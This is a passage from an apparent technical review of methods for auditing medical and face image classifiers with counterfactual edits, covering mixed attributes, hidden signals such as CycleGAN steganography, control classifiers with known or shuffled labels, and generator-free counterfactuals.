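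These counterfactuals change everything relevant at once, whereas StylEx changes one style coordinate at a time. Separate edits might have made the background easier to dismiss, but the study did not test them. The study gives auditors a reason to use a sorted grid of real photographs as a baseline for more elaborate methods, since the grid takes almost no effort to make.

### Two attributes in one edit

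A style coordinate scales one feature map, and later layers can use that map to draw more than one attribute. If large pupils and bright eyes usually appear together in the training photographs, the generator is less likely to learn separate maps for them.

Suppose an edit enlarges the pupils by one unit, brightens the eyes by one unit and lowers the cat logit by 0.8. If the two effects simply add up, then

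$$\beta_{\text{pupil}} + \beta_{\text{bright}} = -0.8$$

If an edit changes both the pupils and the brightness of the eyes, the auditor cannot tell from that edit alone how much each contributes to the change in the logit, however many photographs are edited. A second edit that changes the two in different proportions can separate their effects. For example, if the first edit lowers the logit by 0.8 and brightening the eyes alone lowers it by 0.6, the pupils account for only 0.2, which would take a probability of 0.90 down to about 0.88.

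*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mixing. Its generator is a diffusion model with seven inputs, one for each sign in a checklist dermatologists use for melanoma. Raising an input from 0 to 1 should add that sign to a lesion. A separate network, trained on expert labels, estimated how much of each sign the images contained.

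The pigmentation knob raised the network's estimate of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its estimate of blue-white veil by 7.2. Veils are rare, so the veil estimate probably varies little across real images, and 7.2 standard deviations may be a modest visible change. Even so, an auditor who went only by the knob's name would have attributed the whole effect to pigmentation.

To estimate how much each change contributed, Rahman and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in a classifier's logit from the changes in all seven signs and in average colour. By this estimate, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation knob's effect on six melanoma classifiers. In 31 series of images where pigmentation rose more than any other sign, the knob still raised the melanoma logit of all six. This is reasonable evidence that the veil was not the main cause. However,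 the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit, so something unmeasured may have contributed.

Mixed edits can also hide an attribute's effect, so a small change in the logit after such an edit is poor evidence that a classifier ignores the attribute. The knob for blood vessels raised the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average. The regression estimated that the vessels themselves raised it by 0.40 to 1.25, while unintended changes in the other signs lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77.

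An auditor could fit a similar regression for a GAN by measuring named attributes before and after each style edit, provided the edits mix the attributes in different proportions. The percentages for the melanoma classifiers don't apply here, because such percentages depend on the generator.

### Signals that people overlook

The second attribute in an edit may be too faint to see. CycleGAN, whose architecture DeGrave and colleagues borrowed for their skin-lesion audit, is known to produce such signals. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. A map omits most of what a photograph shows, but training penalised the network if it could not recover the original photograph from the map. The network therefore learned to hide information about the photograph in the map, as a fine, almost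 imperceptible pattern.

The generators in the skin-lesion audit had to pass a similar round trip. A generator that removed the hairs from a picture had to be able to restore them, which is easier if the edited picture keeps a faint record of where they were. That record would not necessarily affect the melanoma score. But the generators also had to produce a target score, and a faint pattern that changes the classifier's output would help them reach it.

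StylEx could develop such a signal in another way. Its generator receives the classifier's output for an image and is trained to produce an image that gets the same output. It could do this by drawing a faint pattern that grows stronger as the intended score rises. One or more style coordinates might then control the pattern, and AttFind would tend to select them because it selects coordinates with large effects on the classifier's output. If one of these coordinates also thickened the eyebrows, people would report that the classifier relies on eyebrows. The discriminator may prevent this by learning to detect the pattern, but this is not guaranteed.

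In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator, with the classifier in the loop, to generate counterfactual images from the classifier's features. When they penalised differences from the original pixels, the generator began to add noise that was invisible to people but changed the predicted class. They replaced this penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between the classifier's features.

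The paper that introduced Mirror-CFE tested counterfactuals for hidden signals by blurring them slightly, which destroys fine patterns, and running the classifier again. On handwritten digits, every counterfactual from the GAN-based method ExpGAN was classified as its target class before blurring, but only 61% were afterwards. The rate fell from 100% to 79% for C3LT, which edits the latent vectors of a trained generator, and from 100% to 99% for Mirror-CFE.

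The blur test is easy to run on StylEx images, but it can be wrong in both directions. Blurring also removes real detail, such as a thin retinal vessel, so a fall in the score does not prove that a hidden pattern was responsible. A steady score does not rule out a hidden pattern either. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the earliest Mirror-CFE counterfactual in their blood-cell example as adversarial, yet 99% of such counterfactuals for blood cells kept their target class after blurring.

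A better check is to change the attribute without the generator, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they shifted the colours of real skin images. For the haemoglobin classifier, an auditor could photograph the same eyes with and without eyeliner. The auditor could not change some other attributes this way, such as the width of a patient's arterioles. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* cautioned in 2017 that researchers needed better ways to characterise natural images before they could rely on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

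### Classifiers with a known answer

Another way to test an audit is to run it on classifiers trained to detect a known attribute. Luo and colleagues did this with the fringe in their age classifier, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues did it with surgical markings in drawn skin lesions. Both methods found the planted attribute.

Li and Xu's broader test provided little evidence that their search usually finds the planted attribute. On average, the directions found by a simpler baseline, the Hessian Penalty, were slightly closer to that attribute, but they also overlapped more with the attribute the classifier was supposed to predict. These experiments used variational autoencoders, another kind of generator, so they do not measure how well the search works with a GAN.

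Researchers can be wrong about which attribute a control classifier relies on, as Rahman and colleagues found. They trained one control on images labelled high or low for pigmentation and another on images labelled high or low for blue-white veil. Before running their audit, they wrote down that it would be valid only if each control responded most strongly to the knob for its own attribute in at least three of four starting settings. The pigmentation control did so in all four, but the veil control did so in none, so the audit was not valid under their rule.

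The control was faulty. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more, so the group with "high" veil labels contained hardly any veils. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier had presumably learned the larger difference, and the audit reported a strong response to the vessel knob. Concept activation passed the veil control because its example images came from the same faulty labels.

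Rahman and colleagues then trained 16 control classifiers on matched pairs of images. The images in each pair differed strongly in one sign but had similar labels for the other six, and each classifier learned to tell the two sides of the pairs apart. All 16 responded most to the latent coordinate for their sign in at least three of the four settings. Concept activation identified the correct sign for 11 of them.

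The labels for these controls came from the same network that had labelled the generator's training images, so an error in that network could have produced false agreement. With labels from the second network, the audit passed all 12 controls, which covered pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation. Regression structures, areas where part of a lesion has faded, had too few matching pairs to test.

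The results are good, but the 28 passes are not independent, because each group of four controls shared its image pairs and differed only in random seed or architecture. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the concept as the unit of evidence. They also designed the matched controls after the first rule had failed, though before seeing the new controls' results. Both labelling networks learned from the same expert labels, so they may make the same mistakes.

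### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

An audit should also report little when there is little to find. To test this, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on real skin images with randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers could not learn what melanoma looks like, but their outputs could still change when the generator darkened a lesion.

Across the 18 classifiers, 13% of the combinations of knob and starting setting gave a statistically significant positive response. Four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors under the rule for matched controls. Eleven responded more to the pigmentation knob than to any other.

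These responses are real in that editing the latent coordinate does change the classifier's output. They are statistically significant because the test checks whether the change is consistent across many generated images, and even a tiny change can be very consistent when the classifier is fixed. The test does not check whether a classifier trained on meaningless labels would have responded just as much.

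Comparing sizes requires a common scale, because some networks produce a much wider range of logits than others. The first shuffled-label classifier had a largest effect of only 0.023 times the typical value for the melanoma classifiers, which looked like a clear pass. But its logits hardly varied at all. After Rahman and colleagues divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits on real images, the ratio rose to 0.47. They went on to use a standardised margin,

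$$m_t = \frac{\Delta_t - \max_{j \neq t} \Delta_j}{\sigma}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the effect of the knob for the expected sign, $\Delta_j$ the effect of another knob and $\sigma$ that standard deviation. The margin separated the matched controls from every shuffled-label classifier in all eight cases for pigment network, all eight for blood vessels and seven of eight for pigmentation. For regression structures the margins were close to zero, so the earlier passes for that sign were weak.

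The six main melanoma classifiers responded more strongly to pigmentation, on average, than the shuffled-label classifiers did, with means of 1.01 and 0.23 on the standardised scale. Five of the six exceeded the shuffled-label classifiers' 95th percentile of 0.88. With only 18 classifiers for comparison, however, the smallest possible tail probability is $1/19$, or 0.053.

The design can also be used for GAN audits, because matched controls and shuffled labels do not depend on how the generator works. A StylEx audit may need them more, because AttFind picks the best of thousands of coordinates and could produce a ranked list even for a classifier that had learned nothing useful, whereas Rahman and colleagues tested seven knobs chosen in advance. A fair comparison would run the entire search on each shuffled-label classifier and measure the largest effects it finds.

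Training time is an obstacle to repeating the melanoma study's checks with StylEx, which trains a new generator for each classifier. The melanoma study used one diffusion model for all its classifiers. Repeating its 28 matched controls and 18 shuffled-label classifiers would take 46 generators, or about a year on the hardware that Lang and colleagues used for eight days per generator. An auditor could use a single unguided GAN instead, but that would test only the search, not the classifier-guided training. Rahman and colleagues did not test a GAN, so their pass rates don't measure how often StylEx would recover a known target.

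### What the generator cannot draw

Editing cannot reveal a cue that the generator cannot produce, a limitation that applies to the retinal generator that produced only healthy eyes. Similarly, if a generator cannot add a metal token to a chest X-ray, the token will be missing from the ranking even if it is the classifier's strongest cue.

Guided training makes such gaps less likely, but it is weakest for rare cues because it minimizes the average loss. Suppose that leaving out the token adds 2.65 to the loss on each affected image, as in the earlier example of a missing lesion. If one X-ray in a thousand has a token, the average loss rises by less than 0.003, so training does very little to make the generator draw it.

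Comparing the classifier's score for each photograph with its score for the unedited reconstruction can reveal that the reconstruction lacks a cue the classifier uses, unless the generator has replaced that cue with another that has the same effect on the score.

Attributes can also be lost later, when AttFind or the medical filter selects coordinates and when an expert chooses which ones to show the panel. A high flip rate doesn't show that the remaining list is complete, because changing a few attributes can flip most decisions even if the classifier also uses others.

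An auditor can estimate how much a procedure misses, though no test can prove that its list is complete. They could plant cues of many kinds (small and large, common and rare, local and spread over the whole image), run everything from generator training to the expert review, and count how many of the cues are found. The result would apply only to cues like the planted ones. The grid of sorted photographs is a useful supplement because it can show a token that the generator never learned, but it cannot separate attributes that always occur together in real photographs.

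### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues argue for removing the generator. Their method moves pixel values in one image towards values from a similar image that the classifier assigns to the other class. Because no generator is trained, the edits cannot contain a hidden signal learned during its training, and an auditor can trace every change to a particular source image.

Kelly and colleagues also retrained GANterfactual, the GAN that Mertes and colleagues had used for X-rays, on brain scans and skin lesions. Its edited images resembled one another far more than the original images did. They conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut, turning every image into much the same picture. If so, an auditor would see one way to change the classifier's decision and miss the others. They did not test StylEx, and they trained GANterfactual with its default settings, so the result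 points to a risk with GANs but doesn't show how common it is.

The usual reply is that images assembled this way may look unnatural. *Explaining in Style* makes this objection to an older method that swaps patches between photographs, and adds that the method does not yield a set of attributes that a person can control. Kelly and colleagues answer that an audit does not need plausible images, because the auditor wants to know, for example, whether a small, medically meaningless change makes a classifier report a tumour.

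This is a fair answer to whether the classifier can fail, but a weaker one to what it uses on ordinary scans, because the classifier may be reacting to the edge of the patch or to pixel values that never occur together in patients. The main comparison also counts an edit as successful if it changes the decision and stays close to the original, so an invisible adversarial pattern would score very well.

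The method takes its pixel values from the most similar image in a reference collection, so it may miss signs of disease that are rare in that collection. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. An auditor could check for patch artefacts by replacing the same rectangle with values from another healthy scan. If the classifier also reports a tumour then, the patch itself is probably responsible.
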